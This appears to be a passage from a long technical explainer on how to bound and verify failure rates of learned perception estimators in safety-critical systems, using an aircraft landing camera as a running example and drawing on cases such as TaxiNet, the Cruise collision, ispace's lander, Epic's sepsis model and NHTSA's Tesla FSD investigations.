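At the 99.99 percent confidence level used in the simulations, the formula cannot give a bound below about 0.6 percent for 2,000 runs. At 95 percent confidence, meeting the landing target would take at least 45 million runs, more than a test without failures would need. The method also isn't suited to the landing camera, because a camera image is not a linear function of the aircraft's position.

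### When the data are not exchangeable

Pantazis and Chong allow any dependence between moments of the same run, as long as the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. Conformal prediction can treat time similarly if the developers score each approach by the largest of its 1,800 errors. The resulting interval covers every frame of a new approach at once, with the chosen average probability.

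Other extensions replace exchangeability with different assumptions:

| Method | Assumption | What it ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Score whole approaches | Approaches are exchangeable, though frames need not be | Average coverage of whole approaches |
| Calibrate on one long recording | The error statistics stay constant, and dependence fades with time | Approximate coverage that improves with longer recordings |
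| Weight the calibration errors | Only the frequencies of conditions change, by known ratios | Average coverage in service |
| Allow for a limited shift | No event's probability changes by more than *d* | Coverage of at least 1 − α − d |
| Adjust the interval after each result | The true value becomes known after each estimate | A long-run share of misses close to α |

Weighting works much like importance sampling. Suppose fog at night makes up 2 percent of the 1,000 calibration approaches but 10 percent of approaches in service. Each of the 20 errors from fog gets a weight of 5, and each of the other 980 gets a weight of about 0.92. The new approach also needs a weight, because its error may be larger than any in the calibration set. If it takes place in fog, its weight is 5 out of a total of 1,005, so the interval is infinite for any miss rate below about 0.5 percent. Without the shift,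 the limit would be 0.1 percent. The weights don't help if the errors in fog have changed, for example because the new airport has dimmer runway lights.

Allowing for a limited shift requires less detailed knowledge, but it is impractical at the landing target. Developers would have to show that no event's probability has risen by even one in ten million, which is harder than measuring the failure probability directly.

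The last method in the table, *adaptive conformal inference*, makes no assumption about how the data change. After each estimate, it updates the miss rate used to calculate the next interval:

new α = old α + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 1 percent and a γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.00495 and makes the next interval wider. Each success raises α by 0.00005, so it takes 99 successes to cancel one miss. The share of misses therefore settles at 1 percent in the long run, even if the conditions keep changing.

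This can suit a battery or a river forecast, where the true value becomes known later and a miss is tolerable. But the guarantee does not cover the next estimate, and the method can meet its long-run target by alternating between intervals that are much too wide and much too narrow. It also needs a reference value for every estimate. At the landing target, a miss would occur only about once in ten million approaches, so the method would detect a change in conditions only after failures had occurred.

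## How does an estimator's error rate become a system's accident risk?

An error rate measures how often estimates are wrong, but an aircraft goes off course only if its autopilot acts on wrong estimates for long enough. Suppose a simple autopilot steers toward the runway's centerline at a sideways speed of 0.2 meters per second for each meter of estimated offset. If the aircraft is on the centerline and the position estimate from a single camera frame is wrong by 12 meters, the autopilot moves the aircraft sideways at 2.4 meters per second for a thirtieth of a second, which is 8 centimeters. If the same error lasts 2.7 seconds, the aircraft ends up 5 meters off the centerline.

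In every row of the table, 1 percent of all frames are wrong by 12 meters to the same side.

| Pattern of wrong frames | Largest displacement | Approaches pushed more than 5 m off |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | a few tenths of a meter | almost none |
| 0.6 seconds in every approach | 1.4 m | none |
| 6 seconds in one approach in ten | 8.4 m | 1 in 10 |
| All of one approach in 100 | 12 m | 1 in 100 |

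The timing of an error also affects the risk, because an aircraft pushed off course early in the approach has time to recover. A real autopilot also smooths out brief errors and follows long ones, though it is more complicated because an aircraft has to bank before it moves sideways.

A Kalman filter can discard any measurement too far from its prediction, which removes isolated errors. But if the errors continue, the prediction becomes less certain with each discarded measurement, and the filter may eventually accept a wrong position. An error that grows slowly may never be far enough from the prediction to be discarded.

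*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, describes the same mismatch. The perception component processes single frames, but the hazard comes from a sequence of frames. In the paper's example, a car repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position, calculates the wrong speed as a result and makes a dangerous left turn. The safety argument therefore needs a formula that links the probability of such a sequence to the probabilities of single-frame errors, and this formula can change with conditions.

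### A taxiing aircraft as a chain of probabilities

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates how the estimator's error rate affects accident risk for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network used to keep an aircraft on the centerline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline. The analysis is *closed-loop*, meaning that it accounts for how each estimate changes the aircraft's course and therefore the next camera image.

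They first divided the taxiway into five zones and the headings into left, straight and right. They then ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and headings and tallied its outputs for each true state in a *confusion matrix*. When the aircraft was heading straight, for example, the network classified 67.5 percent of images as "straight", 30.4 percent as "left" and 2.1 percent as "right".

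In the model, a random draw with these probabilities replaces both the camera and the network. Simple rules describe how the controller responds to an estimate and how the aircraft then moves. The program PRISM adds up the probabilities of every path on which the aircraft strays more than 8 meters from the centerline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

The probability of one such path can be calculated by hand from the published figures. An aircraft heading straight along the center of the taxiway has a 26.6 percent chance of turning right at the first step, mostly because the network misestimates its heading as left. The aircraft is then right of center and heading right. The chance that it continues in that direction is 19.9 percent at the second step and 17.2 percent at the third, after which it leaves the taxiway. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.9 percent. The mirror-image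 path on the left has a probability of about 1 in 18,000, because the network identifies left headings far more reliably than right ones.

Errors also become more common as the aircraft drifts from the centerline. The network identified the zone correctly in 84 percent of images from the center, but in 25 percent from the far left and 36 percent from the far right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data mostly showed aircraft following the centerline. A test run along the centerline would therefore overstate how well the network can bring an aircraft back to it. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this kind of dependence to compute separate error bounds for different states.

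### The assumption about successive errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent draws from a distribution that stays fixed over time. The code for their model makes the stronger assumption that each new estimate depends only on the aircraft's current state, not on the previous error. Under this assumption, the aircraft turns too far within two steps in about 1 percent of runs. If the network instead repeated its first estimate regardless of what the aircraft did, this would happen in 39 percent of runs. Such repetition is an extreme case, but a confusion matrix built from separate images does not measure how long an error lasts.

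The assumption also affects the analysis of their runtime monitor, which checks values inside the network against patterns associated with large errors. The monitor accepted 82.1 percent of the images, and on those the network's accuracy was 76 percent for heading and 66 percent for position, up from 70 and 62 percent without the monitor. The monitor also reduces the chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps from 0.9 to 0.4 percent. When it rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row the system aborts. If rejections are independent, ten in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But if glare causes the rejections and lasts a few seconds, the monitor will probably reject the next nine images too, and the system would then abort far more often than the model predicts.

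Some of the same researchers later extended the model to track lighting from one step to the next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses separate confusion matrices for bright and dark images. The network's heading estimates were correct in 91 percent of bright images and 54 percent of dark ones. The table gives the worst-case probability that an aircraft strays too far from the centerline within 40 steps, given at least a 90 percent chance that it starts centered and straight.

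| Lighting | Probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn again at every step | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to the original analysis, which pooled all the images. Its result is close to the average risk. The accuracy figures imply that about 57 percent of the images were dark, and weighting the first and fourth rows accordingly gives about 33 percent. Pooling hides the fact that almost all of the risk comes from dark conditions.

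When failures are rare, pooling can also give the wrong average accident probability. Suppose an accident takes three wrong estimates in a row, one run in ten takes place in the dark, and the network is wrong 10 percent of the time in the dark and never in the light. The overall error rate is 1 percent. A model that redraws the lighting independently at every step gives an accident probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. If the lighting stays the same throughout a run, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1³, or one in 10,000. This figure still assumes that errors within a dark run are independent, an assumption Watson and colleagues also make.

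A confusion matrix also has sampling error. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with 500 simulated braking runs, 330 of which ended in a crash. Models that treated the observed detection rates as exact gave ranges for the probability of a safe stop that never included the true value. The researchers' method puts a confidence interval around the detection rate at each distance, then widens it because the rate also varies within each distance band. Its ranges always included the true value. The method treats images as independent, although its 181,000 images came from only 500 drives, so the intervals could be too narrow on another system.

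*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a check that uses data from a new environment to estimate the probability that error rates there lie within the model's intervals. The model still draws the environment afresh at each moment, so a developer who wants to represent a dirty lens or a wet runway would have to add a condition that lasts from one moment to the next.

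### What a monitor adds

Redundancy reduces the reliability that each part needs. Suppose the landing camera's estimator produces a dangerous error in one approach out of 10,000, and a monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an undetected error occurs in one approach out of ten million, which meets the target exactly, even though neither part is nearly that reliable alone.

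Now suppose that 1 percent of the estimator's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as fog in front of a camera that both of them use. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The monitor misses all of these errors and one in 1,000 of the others, so the probability of an undetected error is

0.0001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 in a million,

eleven times the target.

| Share of errors that blind the monitor | Undetected errors | Multiple of the target |
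|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 5 million | 2 |
| 1% | 1 in 910,000 | 11 |
| 10% | 1 in 99,000 | 101 |

At a common-cause share of 1 percent, improving the monitor in other respects barely reduces the risk. Even if it caught every error without a common cause, the risk would only fall from eleven times the target to ten.

Redundancy does not reduce the number of approaches needed for testing if the monitor is tested only on errors that occur naturally. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 approaches without a dangerous error support the claim about the estimator, and 3,000 errors, all detected, support the claim about the monitor. But the estimator produces only one error in 10,000 approaches, so collecting 3,000 natural errors takes 30 million approaches, as many as testing the complete system directly. Confirming only that the monitor misses at most 1 percent of errors takes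 about 300 natural errors, or 3 million approaches, and leaves the system's bound at ten times the target.

Developers can get errors much faster by injecting them. They might shift the estimator's output by 12 meters thousands of times a day and check whether the monitor raises an alarm. Such tests can reveal a broken connection or an alarm that comes too late. But fog that causes a natural error also impairs the monitor's own view of the runway. Shifting the output on a clear day leaves that view intact, so the monitor could catch all 3,000 injected errors and still miss every error in fog.

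Injecting the cause of an error, for instance by spraying water on the lens, is better than injecting the error itself because the cause can affect both the estimator and the monitor. Even then, the share of natural errors whose cause also impairs the monitor depends on which causes occur and how often. Developers can only inject the causes they know about, and they have to guess how often each occurs.

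### Do redundant versions fail independently?

Engineers faced this problem with conventional software long before they used neural networks in aircraft. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two fail on the same input.

Butler and Finelli show how much a system's estimated failure probability depends on assuming that its versions fail independently. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, and their failures are independent, the system's failure probability is about 3 in a trillion per execution, or about one in 100 million per hour at one execution a second. Without the assumption of independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere between zero and about 1 percent.

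In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions of one program. Butler and Finelli report that the versions ran on a million inputs and failed on an average of 0.07 percent of them. If failures were independent, two versions that each failed on 700 inputs would both fail on the same input only about 0.5 times on average. Knight and Leveson found many more shared failures than independence predicts and rejected the assumption at the 99 percent confidence level. Other researchers later confirmed the result.

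Versions that share no code can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each version fails on 7 percent of those, and no version fails on the rest. The average failure rate is again 0.07 percent. But two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.07² of all inputs, or 49 in a million, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

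The same explanation fits neural networks, since fog at the end of the runway makes the image harder for any network to interpret. Gottschalk and colleagues, who estimated the cost of labeling enough images to test a car, also found that networks doing the same vision task made correlated errors. The errors remained correlated when the networks had separate training data and different architectures. Giving each network a different view of the object reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the full savings in test data that independent errors would allow.

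Butler and Finelli argue that a longer test cannot establish independence at very high reliability. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely include no joint failure, and the developers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then estimate about 3 system failures in ten billion hours, when the real rate is more than 300 times higher. To rule this out, they would have to measure the rate of joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system as a black box. Experiments can therefore refute independence where failures are common but cannot confirm it where they are extremely rare.

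This is a reason not to multiply the failure rates, but redundancy can still be worthwhile. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that even in Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three versions helped considerably on average. Some aircraft flight controls and railway signals with diverse software have also proved very reliable over long service.

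### Different sensors and simple monitors

If testing cannot establish independence, engineers can look for physical reasons to expect it. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to expect computers with separate housings, separate power supplies and good shielding to break down independently. A similar argument supports combining a camera with satellite navigation, because fog that hides a runway hardly affects satellite signals, and jamming the receiver doesn't affect the camera's images.

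The case weakens wherever the two systems share something, such as runway coordinates, a clock or a power supply. Engineers have to list the shared parts and bound the risk from each. In the running example, the system stays within twice its target only if all common causes together account for at most about one in 1,000 of the estimator's errors. A second camera network would be unlikely to meet that limit, because fog alone could account for a larger share.

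A monitor can also be far simpler than the estimator. To compare the position estimated from the camera with one from satellite navigation, it only has to subtract one from the other and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. Engineers may be able to prove that such a short program is correct.

Littlewood and John Rushby developed an argument that makes use of this simplicity, which Burns and Littlewood explain and extend. It concerns two channels, either of which can keep the system safe. Channel A is complex and fails with a known probability. Channel B is so simple that it may be *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail. Instead of estimating how often B fails, the assessor estimates the probability that B is imperfect. Then

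P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, the calculation uses the worst case, in which B fails every time A does. A's probability of failure can be multiplied by B's probability of imperfection because whether B is perfect depends on its design and doesn't vary from one approach to the next. Fog may make an imperfect B more likely to fail, but it doesn't affect whether B is perfect. Two ordinary failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied this way, because the same fog could raise both.

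If the landing estimator fails once in 10,000 approaches and the assessor is 99.9 percent sure that the monitor is perfect, the bound is one in ten million. The difficulty is then in making these two estimates. Someone who has misunderstood how the aircraft will be used may be too optimistic about both channels, which makes the errors in the two estimates related. Burns and Littlewood argue that engineers can avoid this problem for one kind of failure, missed computing deadlines, by assessing channel A through measurement and channel B through analysis of its code. They acknowledge that the code analysis can be wrong, for example because the processor's manual contains a mistake.

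For the landing monitor, perfection is plausible only for the program that compares the two positions. A satellite receiver is certainly not perfect, so the bound needs another term:

P(undetected error) ≤ P(estimator fails) × P(program is imperfect) + P(both positions are wrong in a way that hides the error).

The second term is the common-cause problem again, and engineers have to bound it with evidence about the two sensors.

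## Why do estimators that passed their tests fail in service?

Suppose the landing camera passes its test of 1,000 approaches, enters service, and then estimates an aircraft's position 12 meters to the side of its true position without a warning. The test may have been too short to catch a rare failure. Or the conditions may have changed since the test, the aircraft may have met something nobody had thought to list, or the crew may have used the estimate for a purpose the test did not cover.

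| Cause | Example for the landing camera | What developers could have learned from the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failure in tested conditions | The estimator fails in one ordinary approach out of 10,000 | An upper bound of 0.3%, which allows for such a failure |
| Change in conditions | Fog at night becomes five times as common | The failure bound in fog, if they recorded the weather |
| Condition nobody listed | A wet road beside the runway looks like a runway | Roughly how often approaches bring something new |
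| New purpose | The crew uses the estimate to steer on a taxiway, where an error of 1 meter matters | How often errors exceed 1 meter |

The last row needs only a new calculation. If the test errors average 0.6 meters to the right with a standard deviation of 0.8 meters, and are roughly Gaussian, about a third of them exceed 1 meter. A real failure can have several of these causes at once, and investigators can't always separate them.

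### A failure the test allowed for

An estimator that fails once in 10,000 approaches will probably pass the landing test, but a fleet that uses it for 100,000 approaches a year would have about ten failures a year. Those failures would be consistent with the test result, because a failure rate at the test's upper bound of 0.3 percent would produce about 300.

In a very rare situation on October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters). Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the car's software had misjudged her location and classified the frontal impact as a side impact. The wrong classification made the car pull over, as it was programmed to do after some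 collisions.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, that without the change a similar event with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had reported about 5 million driverless miles by then. At the estimated rates, the chance of such an event in that distance was only 5 to 39 percent, so a record without one would have been weak evidence that the problem was absent.

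Cruise's cars used neural networks to recognize people and vehicles, but the recall did not specify whether the component that classified the collision was learned. The rates also do not show whether the engineers had overlooked this kind of collision or had considered it and handled it badly.

### When conditions change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions that produced the test data and those met in service. The National Academies define it relative to the training data and give three possible causes: the training data cover parts of the operating domain poorly, they come from a simulator, or rare cases become more common after deployment. The Academies say the last is frequent in medical imaging, when developers train a system on patients at a university hospital and then use it at one that treats mostly veterans or rural patients.

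If the shift from testing to service changes only how often each condition occurs, developers can reweight their test results. But if it also changes how the estimator performs in a condition, for example because an airport installs new runway lights, the old results for that condition may no longer apply.

Developers can look for a shift by comparing test images with images from service. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring each image's average brightness, its contrast (the standard deviation of its gray levels) and its entropy, which indicates how much texture it contains. Developers need such summaries because even a color image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, too many for most statistical comparisons.

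If brightness values clearly follow a different distribution in service than in testing, so do the images. But the images can differ even when such measures match, because two sets of images can have the same brightness, contrast and entropy and still show different runways. Automatic brightness correction can also hide a shift, since it may give a night image the same average brightness as a day image but cannot restore details the camera never recorded.

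Conventional estimators are vulnerable to distribution shift too. The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 because of a conventional altitude estimator. According to the company's analysis, published a month later, the lander flew over a crater rim where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometers, and its measured altitude jumped. To protect the lander from a broken sensor, the software was designed to reject measurements far from its own estimate, so it rejected the correct readings from then on. When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometers above the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of propellant, then fell.

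ispace had moved the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021. It named this decision as a major contributing factor and said its landing simulations had not adequately represented the terrain along the route. The simulations therefore supported a claim about a different flight from the one the lander made.

ispace's second lander also crashed, in June 2025, but the company attributed that loss to the laser rangefinder, which began to deliver valid altitudes too late for the lander to slow down.

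### Equal test scores, different behavior

A shift can affect two networks very differently even if they had identical test scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. The model the developers get may then depend on the random numbers that set its initial parameters.

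A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network makes two measurements of the aircraft's sideways position, *m* from the runway's painted markings and *e* from the edges of the pavement, and combines them as

estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × e.

If m and e agree in every training and test image, every value of w gives the same errors, so neither training nor testing can favor one value over another. If snow then covers one edge of the pavement and shifts e by 10 meters, a network with a w of 0.9 is off by a harmless 1 meter, but one with a w of 0.1 is off by 9 meters and exceeds the alert limit.

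D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in deep-learning systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, checked that their ordinary test scores were about equal, and then gave them *stress tests*. They found evidence of underspecification in every application. Some models did much better than others on the stress tests, whereas all of them would have got worse by the same amount if the new data were simply harder.

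They describe three kinds of stress test, which the landing developers could adapt:

- Stratified tests compare performance across groups, such as wet and dry runways.
- Shifted tests use data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as images from another camera.
- Contrastive tests change one thing in an image, for instance by adding snow to one edge of the runway, and check whether the estimate changes when it shouldn't.

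Underspecification is different from having a test that rewards the wrong behavior. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so a network that used them would score better on the test than one that ignored them. Retraining with a different random seed would not change that. When the process is underspecified, retraining may well produce a safer network, but the developers can't identify it with the ordinary test.

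A later method, described in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), searches for such alternatives by training several models to perform similarly on familiar data and differently on unfamiliar data. The number of models the method can find indicates how underspecified a task is, and the paper concludes that all but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified to some extent. It also notes that a model may do well on one set of unfamiliar data by accident. Passing a test on snow is therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work on sand.

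A statistical bound still holds for a locked network in the tested conditions. If one network completes 1,000 approaches without a failure, the 0.3 percent bound applies to it whatever features it uses. But the bound doesn't apply to a second network from the same training process. A good service record for similar networks is also weaker evidence than it seems, especially if the new network will work in other conditions.

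Cima and colleagues note that different models are likely to behave differently on unfamiliar data, so developers can use disagreement between several networks as a warning. But networks that all rely on the pavement's edges will agree on a wrong position in snow.

### The traffic cone and the helicopter

A network can also respond to an object its developers never considered. The second project of EASA and Daedalean studied a learned detector that finds other aircraft in camera images. Cima and colleagues show an image from an internal demonstration in which the detector labeled a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training images had included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a pylon with a similar triangular shape (Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* also describes the example).

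The network had probably learned to treat the triangle as a sign of a helicopter. Cima and colleagues point out the resemblance but report no experiment confirming that the network relied on it. A detector that relied on this shape could score well on any test set with many R66s and no cones, because the shortcut gives the right answer there. Adding cones to the test images would have exposed the error, but the testers would have needed to anticipate the confusion.

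Cima and colleagues call an incomplete specification of the operating space one of the most common pitfalls in real applications of machine learning. They propose examining which parts of an image influence the output, in addition to scoring the output. The simplest way is to cover one part of the image at a time and see whether the output changes. If the network stops detecting the helicopter when the pylon is covered, but still detects it when the cabin is covered, the developers know to test the network's reliance on the pylon next.

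Cima and colleagues cite experiments showing that some popular methods of this kind produce much the same picture whether or not the network has been trained, so the picture is not evidence of what the network learned. A developer who sees a plausible highlight on the helicopter may become more confident for no good reason.

The National Academies observe that systems in open environments will encounter new kinds of objects even inside their operating domain. They recommend that such systems detect novelty, but explain why no detector is perfect. A network learns only those features that help with its training task. If every road in the training images is dry, nothing in training teaches the network to represent wetness, and it may treat a wet road as an ordinary member of a known class. More varied training data help, but nobody can be sure that the data vary in every way that will matter.

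### Estimating how much remains unseen

Developers can't list conditions they haven't thought of, but they can estimate how often the next approach will bring one. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If *N₁* conditions appeared exactly once in *n* independent approaches, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next approach brings an unseen condition is

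N₁ / n.

With 12 such conditions in 1,000 approaches, the estimate is 1.2 percent.

To see why it works, remove one approach from the record and ask whether its condition appears among the other 999. The answer is no for exactly 12 of the 1,000 approaches, so 1.2 percent of them would have been new compared with all the rest. More formally, if condition *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of conditions that appear once is

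Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing by n gives the chance that an approach includes a condition not found in n − 1 others. The difference between 999 and 1,000 approaches is negligible here.

The estimate has a standard error of about √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of conditions that appeared exactly twice. If N₂ is 4, the standard error is 0.45 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 0.5 or 2 percent.

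The result depends on how the developers define a condition. If they distinguish only day from night, both appear hundreds of times and the estimate is zero. If they record the sun's angle, the wind and the visibility to several decimal places, no two approaches are alike and the estimate is 100 percent. Both estimates are correct for their definitions, but neither is useful. A good definition would group approaches that the estimator handles in the same way, which requires knowing what the network responds to. If the developers did not record roads beside the runway, they would count an approach past a wet road as an ordinary clear-evening approach.

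The approaches also have to be independent. Suppose the developers fly 100 approaches to each of ten airports and treat each airport as a condition. No airport appears only once, so the estimate is zero, even though the first flight to an eleventh airport is certain to bring a new condition.

An unseen condition need not cause a failure. The two probabilities combine as

P(unseen condition and failure) = P(unseen condition) × P(failure, given an unseen condition).

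A network may handle an unfamiliar shade of pavement well. But with a 1.2 percent chance of an unseen condition, the landing camera meets its target only if the network fails in at most one in 120,000 approaches with such conditions. The test offers little evidence that the failure rate is this low. Twelve approaches each had a condition that appeared nowhere else in the test, and the estimator succeeded in all of them. If we treat them as independent trials, 12 successes give an upper bound of 22 percent on the failure rate in new conditions. Multiplying this by 1.2 percent bounds the chance of a failure in a new condition at about 0.26 percent, hardly better than the 0.3 percent from counting approaches.

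The estimate is also too coarse to reveal a single dangerous condition. Suppose the test covers every condition except the wet road, which one approach in 5,000 passes. The true probability of an unseen condition is then 0.02 percent, and the developers would be right to consider their test nearly complete. Yet that road alone could raise the estimator's failure rate far above its target.

### A score tested for one purpose and used for another

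Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, offers a learned model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The original version was a regression model fitted to about 405,000 patient encounters. Hospitals want an early warning so that doctors can treat patients sooner.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent. At the alarm threshold used in the study, the model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases and raised an alarm for 18 percent of all stays. Only 12 percent of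 those alarms were for patients who had sepsis.

The study shows that the model did not perform as advertised at this hospital, but not exactly why. The patients differed from those in the development data, and so did the definition of sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it.

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), examined timing more closely, using records from 2018 to 2020. When predictions from the whole hospital stay were included, the model ranked patients with sepsis above others 87 percent of the time. That fell to 62 percent when only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted, and to 53 percent when only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, were counted.

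A high score over the whole stay may reflect what doctors already suspected, because the model uses records that include their orders and tests. That is adequate for sorting records afterward but not for warning a doctor who has noticed nothing. The researchers could detect this problem with the hospital's existing data by scoring the model at the time when its output would be useful.

Epic released a revised version in 2022. According to the news outlet STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The patient records in both Michigan studies predate these changes, so their results do not measure the current model's performance.

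### Tesla's driving system in poor visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, after four crashes in poor visibility. FSD uses neural networks to interpret camera images and requires driver supervision. The investigation concerns FSD's *degradation detection*, a runtime monitor that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA does not say whether this monitor is learned.

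Tesla introduced the monitor when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

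Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

Tesla had anticipated glare and fog, since it had built a component to recognize reduced visibility. NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust relatively common during driving in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July. The agency asks for test results in these conditions, the distance at which the cars can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and any validation done before or after the change to cameras alone. Until such records are public, outsiders can't tell whether Tesla's tests left out these conditions, included too few of them, or revealed a weakness that the company considered acceptable.

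NHTSA also can't calculate a failure rate from nine crashes without knowing the distance driven with the system in poor visibility. In its letter, it requests monthly mileage for each driving mode. The crash count may be too low, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labeling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA says the evidence raises concerns but has not concluded that the system is defective. The investigation now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

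The same article reports that a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, on October 13, 2026, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active or that poor visibility contributed, so the crash can't yet be counted as a failure of the estimator or its monitor.

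A monitor that depends on the same cameras as the estimator is vulnerable to common-cause failures. The National Academies also warn that if a system uses a learned component to decide whether it is inside its operating domain, errors in that component can threaten safety.

A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, shows how hard it can be to attribute a crash to an estimator. It covers traffic violations by cars using FSD, which NHTSA says occurred mostly at intersections. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) lists 58 reports in the initial evidence, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six crashes, a car ran a red light at an intersection and collided with another vehicle. Some owners complained that the system had misread traffic lights, and others that it had not stopped fully at a red light.

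If the software mistook a red light for green, the estimate was wrong, and more test images of traffic lights might have revealed the problem. If it recognized the red light and drove on, the estimate was right but the decision was wrong, and even a perfect score on traffic-light images would not rule out such a crash.

### When a failure should change the stated probability

A failure that seems unpredicted may be consistent with the failure probability that the developers stated, so that only its time and place were unexpected. Or it may show that this probability did not apply, because the conditions, the software or the use differed from those in the test.

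A single failure is stronger evidence against a stricter claim. One failure in the first 10,000 approaches in service is unsurprising if the developers claimed only that the failure rate was at most 0.3 percent, but surprising if they claimed one failure in ten million approaches.

Suppose an assessor initially gives a 99 percent chance that the strict claim holds and a 1 percent chance that conditions in service raise the failure rate to one in 10,000. Exactly one failure in the first 10,000 approaches has a probability of about 0.1 percent in the first case and 37 percent in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim does not hold rises from 1 percent to

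(0.01 × 0.37) / (0.01 × 0.37 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 79 percent.

The developers may then reply that the failure was bad luck, but the assessor should establish its cause before accepting that explanation. If the airport had a kind of lighting absent from the test, the stated probability did not apply to that approach. If the conditions were ordinary and well represented in the test, the claimed rate becomes doubtful.

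A probability can serve this purpose only if it was recorded before the accident. After the San Francisco collision, when engineers already knew what to look for, Cruise estimated that such an event would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The estimate helps in judging how urgent the repair was, but it does not show that Cruise had predicted the collision.

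## What do regulators accept, and what can monitoring in service detect?

Aviation regulators approve conventional software without requiring a measurement of its failure probability. They set numerical targets for an aircraft's systems, such as at most one hazardous failure in ten million flight hours, and manufacturers calculate whether random failures of wires, pumps and computers stay within them. But software doesn't wear out, and testing can't demonstrate such low failure rates for it, so regulators assess how carefully engineers developed it. The worse the effect of a failure, the stricter the *assurance level* the software must meet.

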